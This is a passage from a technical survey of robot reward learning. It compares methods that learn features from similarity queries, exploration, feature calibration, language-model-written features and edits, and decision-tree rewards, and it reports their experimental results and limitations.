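In simulation, this took many answers. For a robot arm whose movements each consisted of 2,037 numbers, a space trained on 100 similarity queries alone was no better than a random network. A space trained on 1,000 queries predicted the four true features and the choices under 20 new rewards better than the alternatives, including features learned from the same number of preference queries. Those preference-trained features often did worse than random ones, and the researchers suspect that many of them were spurious.

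The user study was smaller and its effects were weaker. Ten people each answered 100 similarity queries about a robot arm for which only table height and laptop distance mattered. The space learned from their answers predicted those two features about twice as well as a random network did. Each person then answered preference queries under an assigned scenario, such as one with smoke in the kitchen where the robot should stay high above the table. Rewards built on the shared space predicted choices better than rewards built on random features. They did almost as well for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training, which is evidence that the space transfers to new users. However, the researchers had told everyone which two features to consider, and some participants struggled to weigh one against the other when judging similarity. Their similarity answers may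 therefore have partly reflected their preferences.

### Features from what people choose to try

Answering a thousand similarity questions is tedious and doesn't bring the user any closer to a robot she likes. Contrastive learning from exploratory actions (CLEA), the 2025 method of Dennler and colleagues, gets its labels from the options people try while customizing a robot, which they do anyway. The 25 people who designed signals for the item-finding robot could browse up to about 100 options at a time, from 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements, and try any of them on the robot. CLEA sorts the options on each screen into those the person tried and those she ignored. It then draws two options from one group and one from the other and applies SIRL's triplet loss, which moves options from the same group closer together.

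Each participant tried about 73 options on average and spent roughly nine seconds on each, while answering a direct question about which of three signals they preferred took 27 seconds. The labels are crude, since people may skip an option because they didn't notice it, and many of the options they tried seemed unrelated to what they finally wanted. The method relies on these errors averaging out over many people. It also relies on people being curious, and Dennler and colleagues warn that users who already know their robot may explore less.

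In the second study, each of the 42 new participants ranked five signals at a time, ten times over. The researchers fitted a reward for each person on 70% of her data and tested it on the rest. They tried CLEA alone and in combination with two standard ways of compressing data, an autoencoder (AE), which learns to reconstruct its input from a short list of numbers, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which also keeps those numbers close to a standard distribution. Their comparison methods were the AE and VAE without CLEA, a large pretrained network and a random one. They turned the four criteria for good features into these measurements:

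| Criterion | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | How often a neural-network reward predicted held-back choices | CLEA with AE: 97.3% for videos, 94.0% for sounds, 97.1% for head movements |
| Simple | How closely a linear reward matched the person's taste over 100 comparisons, with lists of 8 to 128 features | A version of CLEA was best in 13 of 15 cases |
| Minimal | The same, with only 8 features | A version of CLEA was best for all three kinds of signal |
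| Explainable | How close the person's favourite signal lay to the nearest signal designed by the first group | A version of CLEA was best for all three kinds of signal |

The completeness results show why it helps to learn features from other people. A network that learned each person's reward directly from raw signals reached 93.8% for videos and 90.2% for sounds, but only 56.9% for head movements, where one person's rankings were too few to learn from. However, a random network did about as well as CLEA on head movements, and the differences between methods there were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

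The scores for simplicity and minimality were low in absolute terms, with a maximum of 0.438, where 1 would mean that the estimated taste matched the person's favourite throughout. The best version of CLEA depended on the kind of signal. With eight features, CLEA with AE scored highest for videos, CLEA with VAE for sounds and plain CLEA for head movements, but plain CLEA scored only 0.012 for videos, compared with 0.269 for a VAE without CLEA. A designer would have to try several versions for each new kind of signal.

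The explainability measure suits a robot that explains itself by showing a user earlier designs close to what it has learned she likes. Dennler and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. CLEA scored about 0.24 for videos and 0.25 for sounds, and CLEA with VAE scored 0.31 for head movements.

These numbers are weak evidence of readability, since no participant saw or rated an explanation. A network that gave every signal the same feature values would score a perfect 1 and explain nothing, although it would fail the other tests. The researchers also chose the signals for the rankings because they lay close to the first group's designs in one of the feature spaces under comparison, so some nearness was built in. A few examples from the paper are more informative because they show neighbours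 a user could learn something from. For an image of a map, the nearest images in CLEA's space were also map-like, while the AE and VAE found pictures with a similar square layout.

### When a feature matters only sometimes

Distance from the laptop matters less when the cup is empty. A fixed weight of 2 on that distance cannot express this, and learning a new reward for every level of coffee would be wasteful. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, leave the weight alone and adjust the feature:

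R = θ₁φ′₁(φ₁(s), s) + … + θₙφ′ₙ(φₙ(s), s)

Here φᵢ is an ordinary feature, such as laptop distance, and φ′ᵢ is its calibrated version, a small network that takes the feature's value and the whole state s. In an invented example, a laptop distance of 0.2 is calibrated to 0.2 when the cup is full and 0.9 when it is empty. With the weight still at 2, the feature contributes 0.4 to the reward with a full cup and 1.8 with an empty one.

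A person trains each network by comparing two states and saying in which one the robot better respects a single named feature, or that there is no difference. For instance, if the stove is off in both states, the robot respects "distance from stove" equally well wherever its arm is. These "no difference" answers teach the network when the feature is irrelevant. Ordinary choices between states then determine the weights.

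Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this method with simulated users on three tabletop tasks, in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. They compared it with networks that learned a shared representation from the preferences of up to 50 simulated users, and measured accuracy on ten rewards absent from training. Calibrated features reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference queries, and were up to 15% more accurate when only five to ten queries were available. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features in a task. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because the simulated users' true rewards had exactly the form it assumes. When context affected only one feature, the researchers also told their method which one, reasoning that a real user would know.

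Twelve real people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. Afterwards they inspected four unlabelled versions of each feature and rated every calibrated version above the uncalibrated one. Ratings improved clearly from 25 to 50 answers but little after that. This is better evidence of readability than CLEA's distance measure because people looked at what the robot had learned and judged whether it was right, although they didn't have to predict the robot's behaviour.

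The participants also disagreed about how sharpness should affect the distance from a person. Six of the twelve shared a general view, while the other six described five variants. A feature called "distance from person" can therefore be readable to everybody and still need recalibrating for each new user. In the continuous simulations, the networks often failed to learn that distance from the stove doesn't matter when the stove is off. The method also needs readable features to start from, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that language models could supply them.

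### Asking what decided the choice

If the features already have names, people can also use them when they compare options. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, a person picks the better of two mushrooms and also says which one has the better colour, shape, weight and so on. The method trains a linear reward on both kinds of answer:

loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole mushrooms + β × loss on single features

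The experiments used β = 0.5, which gives the two equal importance.

The method also uses the features people don't mention. If someone explains her choice between two mushrooms by colour and shape alone, the algorithm infers that the other features didn't affect it. It then creates new comparisons by swapping the values of those other features between the mushrooms while keeping her answer. If she mentions two of six features, this can turn one comparison into 16.

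A user's explanation of her choice could help with the laptop that always stands at the left end of the desk. Suppose one route scores 0.2 on both laptop distance and rightness, and another scores 0.8 on both. The user picks the second and says it is because of the laptop. The algorithm swaps the rightness values and adds the comparison that she would prefer (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8). A robot with weights of 0 on laptop distance and 2 on rightness predicts her real choice correctly but gets the new one wrong. No route in the training office could provide this evidence. The inference goes wrong if she also cares slightly about rightness and doesn't think to mention it. The algorithm must also be able to swap features independently, which is easy for a table of mushroom properties but hard for the politeness of a paragraph.

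In simulation, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, and the advantage was largest when only one of the six mushroom features mattered. It also helped in a flight-booking task with 20 rewards, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from descriptions written by real people. These tests measured how quickly the model found the best option under a given reward. Because the environment stayed the same, they show that the method learns efficiently but not that the learned rewards transfer to new environments.

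A study with 36 people, 12 for each kind of query, confirmed the gain in accuracy and also measured effort. People who compared every feature found the task harder and took longer than people who only chose between mushrooms. Those who also described the important features reported no significant extra difficulty, which is odd because they had to compare every feature too. With 12 people in a group, this could easily be chance. The researchers gave participants reward functions to follow, so the study doesn't show how well people can identify the features behind their own preferences.

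### Named features and unnamed spaces

| Method | What the person does | Amount in the user study | Do the features have names? | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERL | Moves the arm from strong to weak | 10 traces per feature | Yes | New states and laptop positions, with an expert teacher |
| SIRL | Picks the two most similar movements of three | 100 queries from each of 10 people | No | New people |
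| CLEA | Browses and tries options | About 73 trials from each of 25 people | No | New people |
| Calibrated features | Judges in which state the robot better respects a feature | 100 queries per feature | Yes | New rewards, with simulated users |
| Feature-level preferences | Compares or mentions features | 30 queries per person | Yes, from the start | None |

Taught features are easier to discuss with the robot, but the user has to work to teach each one and has to know that it matters. With SIRL and CLEA, many people can share the work and nobody has to list the features. There is also better evidence that these two methods transfer to new users. None of the studies compares a named feature set with an unnamed space under the same change of user or surroundings, so they cannot show whether naming features helps or harms transfer.

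The older robot results also need updating, because FERL's advantage in 2022 was over reward networks trained on at most 30 demonstrations. Robometer, trained on far more data, has since transferred to new robots and scenes without anyone teaching it a feature. Taught features might still help adapt such a model to a particular user's preferences, but none of these studies tests this.

The axes of a similarity space have no names because the triplet loss depends only on distances. Rotating the whole space leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing in the loss encourages one axis to stand for the laptop and another for the table. Names can be added later by fitting a map from the space to known features. Bobu and colleagues did this with a linear map to test SIRL, using true features they could compute because they had defined them. In a real kitchen, a user would have to supply examples of each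 feature, much as she does for FERL.

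## Naming and editing features in ordinary language

The coffee user could also tell the robot what is wrong: "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model can turn that sentence into a feature name, such as "distance to laptop", and write a short program that computes the feature from the positions of the arm and the laptop. IRL then sets the weight from her demonstrations, as it would for a hand-written feature. She doesn't have to guide the arm through feature traces or answer similarity questions, and the feature has a name from the start. The language model also adds general knowledge, such as the fact that coffee ruins laptops, which would be hard to convey in a few demonstrations.

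### Finding a missing feature

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, built a method on this division of labour. Their method, ALGAE, starts with a few demonstrations and a single feature, the distance to the goal, and then repeats four steps:

1. Fit the weights of the current features to the demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL.
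2. Plan the best route under the resulting reward.
3. Compare this route with one of the demonstrations, and stop if they are close enough.
4. Otherwise, show both routes to the language model and ask for one feature that explains the difference. Ask again for code that computes this feature, and add it to the list.

When its only feature is the distance to the goal, the coffee robot plans a straight line over the laptop, while the user's demonstration curves around it. The language model receives the coordinates of both routes, the position of the laptop and a description of the task, and would probably propose the distance to the laptop as a new feature. The next fit gives this feature a weight that favours the curve. If the user also kept the cup low and the robot's new route doesn't, another round can add the height above the table. Peng and colleagues give the language model the robot's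 route instead of the current weights because they expect it to interpret behaviour more easily than a list of numbers. They add features one at a time to keep the number of features small.

In the simulations, the algorithm decided when to stop by comparing the two routes using the true features, which it is supposed to discover. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say a user would ideally judge whether the robot is behaving as she wants. Their experiments therefore show that a language model can often name and code a missing feature, but not that the robot can detect on its own that a feature is missing.

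The simulated tests used GPT-4o and measured normalised reward, on which the worst possible route scores 0 and the best scores 1. After training, the researchers moved either the goal or the object that mattered. ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 in three small grid worlds, where the agent had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or fetch water. A simulated arm carrying a coffee cup was more difficult. These are its scores after the objects had moved:

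| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model writes features and weights | Reward learned from raw state | Random route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Cup orientation | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The reward learned from raw state was little better than chance, so the named features helped considerably. The laptop score is the most encouraging because the earlier coffee robot failed when a laptop was moved. For the distance to a person, ALGAE did no better than the language model alone, and some of the other gaps are small for an experiment with three random seeds. When a language model proposed all the features at once, it tended to include irrelevant ones. This problem was worse on Spot, a legged robot with an arm, in a cluttered room. The language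 model added features for every object in sight, and ALGAE's lead was larger than in simulation.

These tests all moved familiar objects or goals, or changed an object's height, but none introduced a new kind of object, such as a phone in place of the laptop.

### Marking what an instruction is about

In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), the language model only marks which of the robot's raw inputs matter for an instruction and doesn't write any features. The inputs in the experiments are 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of a person and a laptop, and one for the height of the table. For "Stay away from the laptop", the language model should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop. A neural network then computes a reward from the 19 numbers and the text of the instruction, so a single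 network can be used for many preferences.

Training adds a penalty to the ordinary IRL loss:

L = L(IRL) + λ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with noise added to input j) − r(s)|

Here r is the reward for the given instruction, and mⱼ is 1 if the language model marked input j as relevant and 0 if it didn't. The sums run over states and inputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If adding noise to one coordinate of the person's position changes the reward from 2.0 to 2.3 under the laptop instruction, the penalty for that input is 0.3 before multiplying by λ, so training pushes the network to ignore where the person stands. The same change in a laptop coordinate adds no penalty. Keeping the unmarked inputs means the network can still use one that the language model left out by mistake, which would be impossible under the simpler approach of deleting them.

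People also give vague instructions, such as "Stay away". A language model then compares the person's demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and works out which object the person was avoiding. ALGAE uses the same kind of comparison to find a missing feature.

The main simulation used five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. For each feature, a simulated user wanted more, wanted less or didn't care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the user who cares about nothing. Hwang and colleagues trained the network on 40 of these preferences, briefly fine-tuned it on 30 others, and tested whether it picked the better of two routes in new arrangements of the objects. Masked IRL matched or beat a network that received the instruction but had no masking penalty, and that network needed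 up to 4.7 times as much data to reach comparable accuracy. Deleting inputs worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model.

The researchers then collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts on a physical arm and tested preferences absent from training. Compared with the network without masking, regret was 59.4% lower with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with the language model's masks. The language model's mistakes account for the difference. Even for clear instructions, about a fifth of the inputs it marked as relevant were irrelevant. This rose to nearly half for vague instructions, and clarifying them first brought it down to about 30%. The clarified instructions contained the right meaning 76.4% of the time on average, but Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of five rounds, so the results for vague instructions are somewhat optimistic.

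A user could read and correct a mask, although the reward network behind it remains opaque. Even a correct mask can't rule out every spurious feature. A robot that has mistakenly learned to keep right needs only the position of its own arm, and the laptop instruction marks this input as relevant, so the penalty wouldn't correct the mistake. For the same reason, it wouldn't correct the feeding robot that Tien and colleagues studied, which was rewarded for pushing the spoon past the mouth.

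### Carrying an intention over to new objects

If the user has mentioned only her laptop, the robot also has to decide what to do about her phone. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, handle new objects without changing the learned reward. A language model compares the demonstrations with neutral routes and writes down the intention behind them, for example "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". When the robot meets new objects, another query asks which of them play the same role as an object from training. Under this intention, a phone plays the role of the laptop, while a wooden bowl becomes a "distractor". The robot then scores a new route ξ with the old reward:

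R_new(ξ) = R(f(ξ))

The function f relabels the objects but does not change quantities such as the arm's pose. The robot then scores its route past the phone as if the phone were a laptop.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. They used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. In the packing task, a user who wants art supplies might demonstrate with a paintbrush, and the robot later has to choose between modelling clay and a toothbrush. The toothbrush has a similar name to the paintbrush and a broomstick looks like it, but modelling clay resembles it in neither way.

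GIFT picked the preferred of two routes more often than methods that matched objects by appearance or by description. It also beat a language model that matched objects without being given the intention and often missed relevant ones. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% for packing and storing and by 7% for the mug and the spill. On a physical arm, it favoured putting modelling clay in the art bag and a phone in the drawer for valuables. These results are the clearest evidence in this group of studies that a reward can transfer to unfamiliar kinds of object.

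The intention is a sentence, so a user could in principle check it before the robot acts on it. This check might be needed because Amin and colleagues warn that the language model varies unpredictably in how general it makes the intention. "Avoid liquids near laptops" would leave the phone unprotected, while "avoid liquids near valuables" might keep the coffee away from an expensive dining table. GIFT cannot yet abstain or ask the user when the right level of generality is unclear. In the experiments, GIFT also received a text description of every object, whereas a household robot would have to produce these descriptions itself and would make some errors.

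### Adding, generalising and masking

ALGAE can only add features, so its list can grow but never shrink, and a feature that is too narrow stays narrow. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which can also generalise and remove features in response to a typed correction. Suppose the coffee robot tracks its distance to the goal and to a wooden bowl when its user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX makes three edits, in this order:

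- Add. The language model checks whether the existing features already account for the correction. They don't, so it proposes the distance to the laptop and, in a separate query, writes the code.
- Generalise. The language model works out why she said it, presumably to protect her devices from liquid, and asks of each feature whether it should cover more objects. The distance to the laptop becomes the distance to electronics, and new code replaces the old.
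- Mask. The language model decides for each feature whether the robot still needs it. The bowl has nothing to do with the correction, so FLEX drops it.

Each object in the scene has a list of properties. The laptop's are "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone's are "phone", "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". To generalise, the code looks up "electronic" objects instead of "laptop". Looking up "metal" would also cover both devices, but the robot would then steer around spoons too. Choosing between the two properties takes common sense, which the language model is meant to provide.

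The demonstrations then set the weights. FLEX uses a correction only as evidence of which features matter, not how much they matter. If the user types "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot ignores "even further", though people often phrase corrections this way.

The researchers first tested the edits in a nine-by-nine grid with seven scenarios, one for each combination. In the kitchen version, the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove", a kettle was also hot, and a fridge was irrelevant. They compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that lists every feature it can think of and then masks, and with a single query that asked the language model for a complete new list. The scores are normalised rewards:

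| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | List everything, then mask | Single query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Generalise and mask | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

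ALGAE's 0.59 in the second row is unsurprising, since the robot already had a stove feature and needed one for all heat sources, and ALGAE cannot broaden a feature. The single query is a fairer comparison because it could make any kind of edit. Its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, and it did worst on the simplest scenario, so breaking the job into steps helped. However, all the methods used GPT-4o, and a newer language model might need less guidance.

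In a further 105 trials of each operation on its own, adding gave an unexpected result 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one of them. The rewards in the table are much better than expected from that error rate, so many of the errors probably did little harm or disappeared in a later step.

### When good behaviour hides a missing feature

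A household robot receives many corrections over months, so the researchers also tested sequences of five on a simulated arm. They used three tasks: carrying coffee near electronics, a lit candle near flammable objects, and a bowling ball near fragile ones. This is the coffee sequence:

| Stage | On the table | Correction | Suitable edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Add the bowl |
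| 2 | Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
| 3 | Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None, as far as the user can see |
| 5 | Phone alone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalise to electronics |

At stage 1, the user is wrong about her own preference and asks for something she doesn't really care about. At stage 4, the robot has no feature for the phone, but it avoids the phone anyway because the laptop is in the same place. She discovers the problem only after the laptop is gone. If she could see the robot's feature list at stage 4, she would notice that it includes the laptop but not the phone. This is a good argument for readable features, because she couldn't have learned this from the robot's behaviour in that scene, however carefully she watched.

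The researchers scored the features from each stage on all five stages to test whether the robot could handle new scenes and remember old lessons. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept its high scores from then on. It presumably generalised to electronics when the user mentioned the laptop, before the phone came up. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, because they collected spurious features and failed to broaden the narrow ones.

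Twelve people then went through such sequences with FLEX, ALGAE and the method that lists everything and masks. At each stage they watched the simulated arm's current movement and a goal movement, and typed a correction. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intent and preserving what was already right. The difference between FLEX and the masking method was clearly significant only for understanding intent. Ratings for ease of use and collaboration also favoured FLEX, but not significantly. When the researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations recorded on a physical arm, FLEX again reached the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

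The study shows that FLEX can handle corrections as people actually phrase them. It gives much less evidence about whether people can read the features. Participants saw replays, camera controls and a text box, but no feature names, weights or code, so they couldn't have caught the missing phone at stage 4. The study also couldn't show whether seeing the features would have prompted better corrections or demonstrations. The researchers told everyone which preference to teach and showed them the ideal movement, whereas a real user has to notice what is wrong by comparing the robot's movement with one she only imagines.

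### When the name and the code disagree

A user would read the name of a feature, but the robot runs the code, and the two can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. FLEX's prompt for the robot arm contains an example function, "distance_to_book", for the language model to imitate. At each moment along a route, the function computes

max(0, 0.4 − horizontal distance to the book)

and it adds up the results. The value is 0.4 when the gripper is directly above the book and 0 when it is more than 0.4 away. A feature named "distance" therefore rises as the arm gets closer. If the language model copies this pattern for the laptop, a robot that has correctly learned to avoid the laptop could report "distance to laptop: −2", and most people would take this to mean that it wants to be near the laptop. The example function for the grid world has almost the same name but rises with distance, up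 to a cap of 3. IRL chooses whichever sign fits the code, so the robot behaves correctly in both cases and only the reader is misled.

Other details of the example function also affect the robot's behaviour. The function ignores height, which is sensible for spills but not obvious from the word "distance". It also averages over all matching objects. If the gripper passes 0.1 from a phone and the phone is the only electronic device, the feature's value is 0.3. Adding two devices on the far side of the desk lowers it to 0.1. At a fixed weight, the robot would therefore take less care around each device as the user bought more, which is probably not what she meant.

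The code could also be wrong. A function with the laptop's coordinates hard-coded would fit every demonstration in the training office but fail once the laptop was moved. FLEX tries to prevent this with a prompt that supplies a function for looking up object positions and includes an instruction to write code that works when objects move. ALGAE scored 0.93 with a moved laptop, which is indirect evidence that its code tracked the laptop's position. But a low score on this kind of test doesn't identify the cause. ALGAE scored only 0.53 on the distance to a person, and the fault could have been in the choice of feature, the code or the weight.

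Software engineers have a similar problem with comments that don't match programs. *METAMON* (2025) describes a tool that generates test cases to record what a program does, then uses a language model to check whether the documentation agrees with them. Its precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.48, so more than a quarter of its alarms were false and it missed about half of the mismatches. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) describes a method that splits a request and the documentation of the resulting code into small units, such as a single condition or formula, and turns each mismatch between them into a question for the user. For the laptop feature, the question might be whether height should count. Such questions would help only if the documentation describes the code correctly.

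Both tools are for general software, and neither the ALGAE nor the FLEX experiments include a separate check that a feature's code matches its name. A basic check would be easy to build. The robot could compute the feature with its arm above the laptop, beside it and across the room, then show the user the three positions and values. If "distance to laptop" came out as 0.4, 0.2 and 0, she would see that the value falls as the arm moves away, when it should rise. Bobu and colleagues did something similar when they showed users plots of the features those users had taught. A user who can program could read the code itself, which matters even more when the entire reward is a program, as in *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025).

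### Unusual preferences

Common sense helps only when the user wants what most people want. Peng and colleagues say ALGAE works only where the language model's expectations agree with the desired behaviour, and the FLEX researchers say their method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Their experiments don't measure how often these failures occur, because they test very conventional preferences: keeping coffee away from electronics, candles away from tissues and bowling balls away from wineglasses. People may well disagree more than these examples suggest, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' participants did about sharp utensils.

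Suppose the coffee user uses a dead laptop as a coaster and tells the robot to put the cup near it. FLEX might generalise this to all electronics, and the robot would then also move coffee towards her phone. Further demonstrations couldn't fix this by changing the weight, because the laptop and the phone share one feature, and no single weight can favour one and avoid the other. She would need the robot to add a separate feature for the phone. But FLEX first has the language model check whether the existing features already cover the correction, and "distance to electronics" appears to.

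## Rewards written as decision trees, programs and short formulas

ALGAE and FLEX still combine their features in a weighted sum, so an exception for the user's dead laptop requires a separate feature. A decision tree or program can express the exception directly with an "if".

Several researchers have therefore restricted the whole reward to a form people can read, such as a small tree of yes-or-no questions, a Python program or a formula with a dozen terms. Such a reward needs no separate explanation, but it may fit people's preferences less well than a neural network does.

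### From preferences to a tree

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned trees from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, then refined the method. It has four stages:

1. Estimate the return, or total reward, of each recorded behaviour. The algorithm adjusts these estimates until the Bradley–Terry formula makes the observed choices as probable as possible. It ignores the features at this stage.
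2. Give each leaf of the tree a reward. The algorithm divides each behaviour's return equally among its steps, then averages the shares of all the steps that fall in the leaf.
3. Grow the tree. The algorithm tries every feature and every threshold, adds the question that helps most, and repeats.
4. Prune the tree by removing questions that contribute too little.

The formula for the second stage is

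reward of leaf ℓ = Σᵢ nᵢ(ℓ) · (gᵢ / Tᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ nᵢ(ℓ)

where gᵢ is the estimated return of behaviour i, Tᵢ is its number of steps and nᵢ(ℓ) is the number of those steps that fall in leaf ℓ.

In an invented example, the coffee robot has recorded three routes of four steps each. Its decision tree first checks whether the cup is within 30 cm of the laptop and, if not, whether the cup is tilted by more than 20 degrees.

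| Route | Estimated return | Return per step | Steps near laptop | Steps away, cup tilted | Steps away, cup level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Tilting | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Over the laptop | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaf reward | | | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The last leaf has six steps, whose shares add up to 4 × 2 + 1 + 0 = 9, so its reward is 1.5. Anybody can now score a new route by hand:

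| Step | Laptop distance | Tilt | Leaf | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 cm | 5° | Away, level | 1.5 |
| 2 | 50 cm | 25° | Away, tilted | 1 |
| 3 | 20 cm | 5° | Near laptop | 0 |
| 4 | 20 cm | 30° | Near laptop | 0 |
| 5 | 60 cm | 5° | Away, level | 1.5 |
| Total | | | | 4 |

Steps 3 and 4 receive the same reward, although the robot tilts the cup over the laptop only in step 4. A reader can see why from the tree, which never tests for tilt near the laptop. Each leaf is a conjunction of test results, much like the features FIRL constructed in 2010. Fitting the tree also determines the thresholds and the rewards.

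Bewley and Lecue grew their trees with the standard rule for regression trees, which picks the question that makes the return estimates within each leaf most alike. Bewley and colleagues instead picked the question that corrects the most mispredicted choices. When pruning, they minimised

mispredicted choices + α × number of leaves

so α is the price of a leaf. If α is worth two choices, a question that corrects only one of them has to go.

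### What the first reward trees revealed

Bewley and Lecue tested their method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, crossing a maze with lava to reach food, and driving a car to a goal. Learning each reward took about 600 choices, or roughly an hour of a person's time. When a program made the choices according to the true reward, agents trained on the resulting trees matched an agent trained on the true reward in the pendulum and car tasks, and did slightly worse in the other two.

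They then collected choices from 62 people. The pendulum and spacecraft rewards worked nearly as well as before, but the maze and car rewards failed. In the maze, most recorded agents that reached the top third went on to the food. The method divides credit equally among all steps, so it gave a high reward to the whole top third. The new agent therefore got no extra reward for continuing to the food.

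The car's tree explained its failure more precisely. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful drives in the recordings went straight ahead. The tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line and, inside the corridor, rewarded facing away from the goal in some cases. These are spurious features of the kind Tien and colleagues studied, and here they are visible in the tree. But Bewley and Lecue made this diagnosis after seeing the car fail, so it doesn't show that a reader would have predicted the failure.

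The timing of feedback also mattered when one person gave it while the agent was still learning. In the first spacecraft run, the tree was fixed after 100 practice flights. At that point it rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. In a later run, the person made the same number of choices over more flights and could respond to the crashes, and the new tree penalised descending too fast.

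The trees learned from people split only on states, never on the agent's actions. This is mildly encouraging for transfer to new dynamics, because a state-only reward is one of the conditions of Fu and colleagues' proof for AIRL. However, Bewley and Lecue did not change the dynamics in their tests.

Bewley and colleagues later used a flight simulator, where an aircraft had to follow, chase or land beside another one. They learned rewards from 1,000 synthetic choices among 200 flights, then measured how far agents using those rewards fell short of an agent using the true reward, as a percentage of the gap between that agent and a random policy. The shortfall with trees was 12% for following, 4% for chasing and 5% for landing, while with neural networks it was almost zero. Trees grown under the older rule had shortfalls of 28%, 13% and 6%. Most of the trees had around 20 leaves. For following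 and landing, the trees predicted the recorded choices better than the networks did but led to worse flying, a mismatch like the one Tien and colleagues found.

The best chase tree had 17 leaves. It used all four features in the true reward and captured the altitude of 50 below which that reward drops sharply. It missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, because its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. It also split on features that are not in the true reward, such as closing speed. One leaf gave a high reward for being far away, which the researchers traced to a single moment in a flight that had gone well overall. They could also identify the 49 comparisons that explained why low altitude scored so badly. A neural network offers no comparable way to trace a reward back to the comparisons behind it, although the researchers did not test whether pilots could use the tree's explanations.

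### Soft splits and what hardening costs

An ordinary tree sends each state to exactly one leaf, and a slight change to a threshold usually changes nothing at all. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, therefore has no direction in which to move. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced the yes-or-no answers with probabilities. A split sends state x to the left with probability

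p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b))

where w weights the inputs, b shifts the threshold, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharp the split is. The reward is the average over all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Every part of the tree then responds smoothly to small changes, so Kalra and Brown could train the splits and the leaf rewards together on people's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

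Suppose a soft version of the coffee tree gives a cup a probability of 0.8 of being away from the laptop and, if it is away, 0.9 of being level. Its soft reward is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.16. Hardening the tree means using only the most probable leaf, here "away, level" with a probability of 0.72, so the reward becomes 1.5. A person can trace the single path to that leaf, but each split still combines all the inputs, so it is harder to put into words than "Is the cup within 30 cm of the laptop?"

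Kalra and Brown used synthetic choices for CartPole and the gridworlds, and an existing set of ranked recordings for the Atari games. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. In the gridworlds, every cell shows a handwritten digit whose value is the reward. The Atari games had to be learned from raw video frames.

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
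| CartPole, usual start (maximum 200) | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| CartPole, start at edge of track | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 |
| Digits 0–3 (% of best possible) | 98.9 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Digits 0–9 (% of best possible) | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Breakout | 12.8 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
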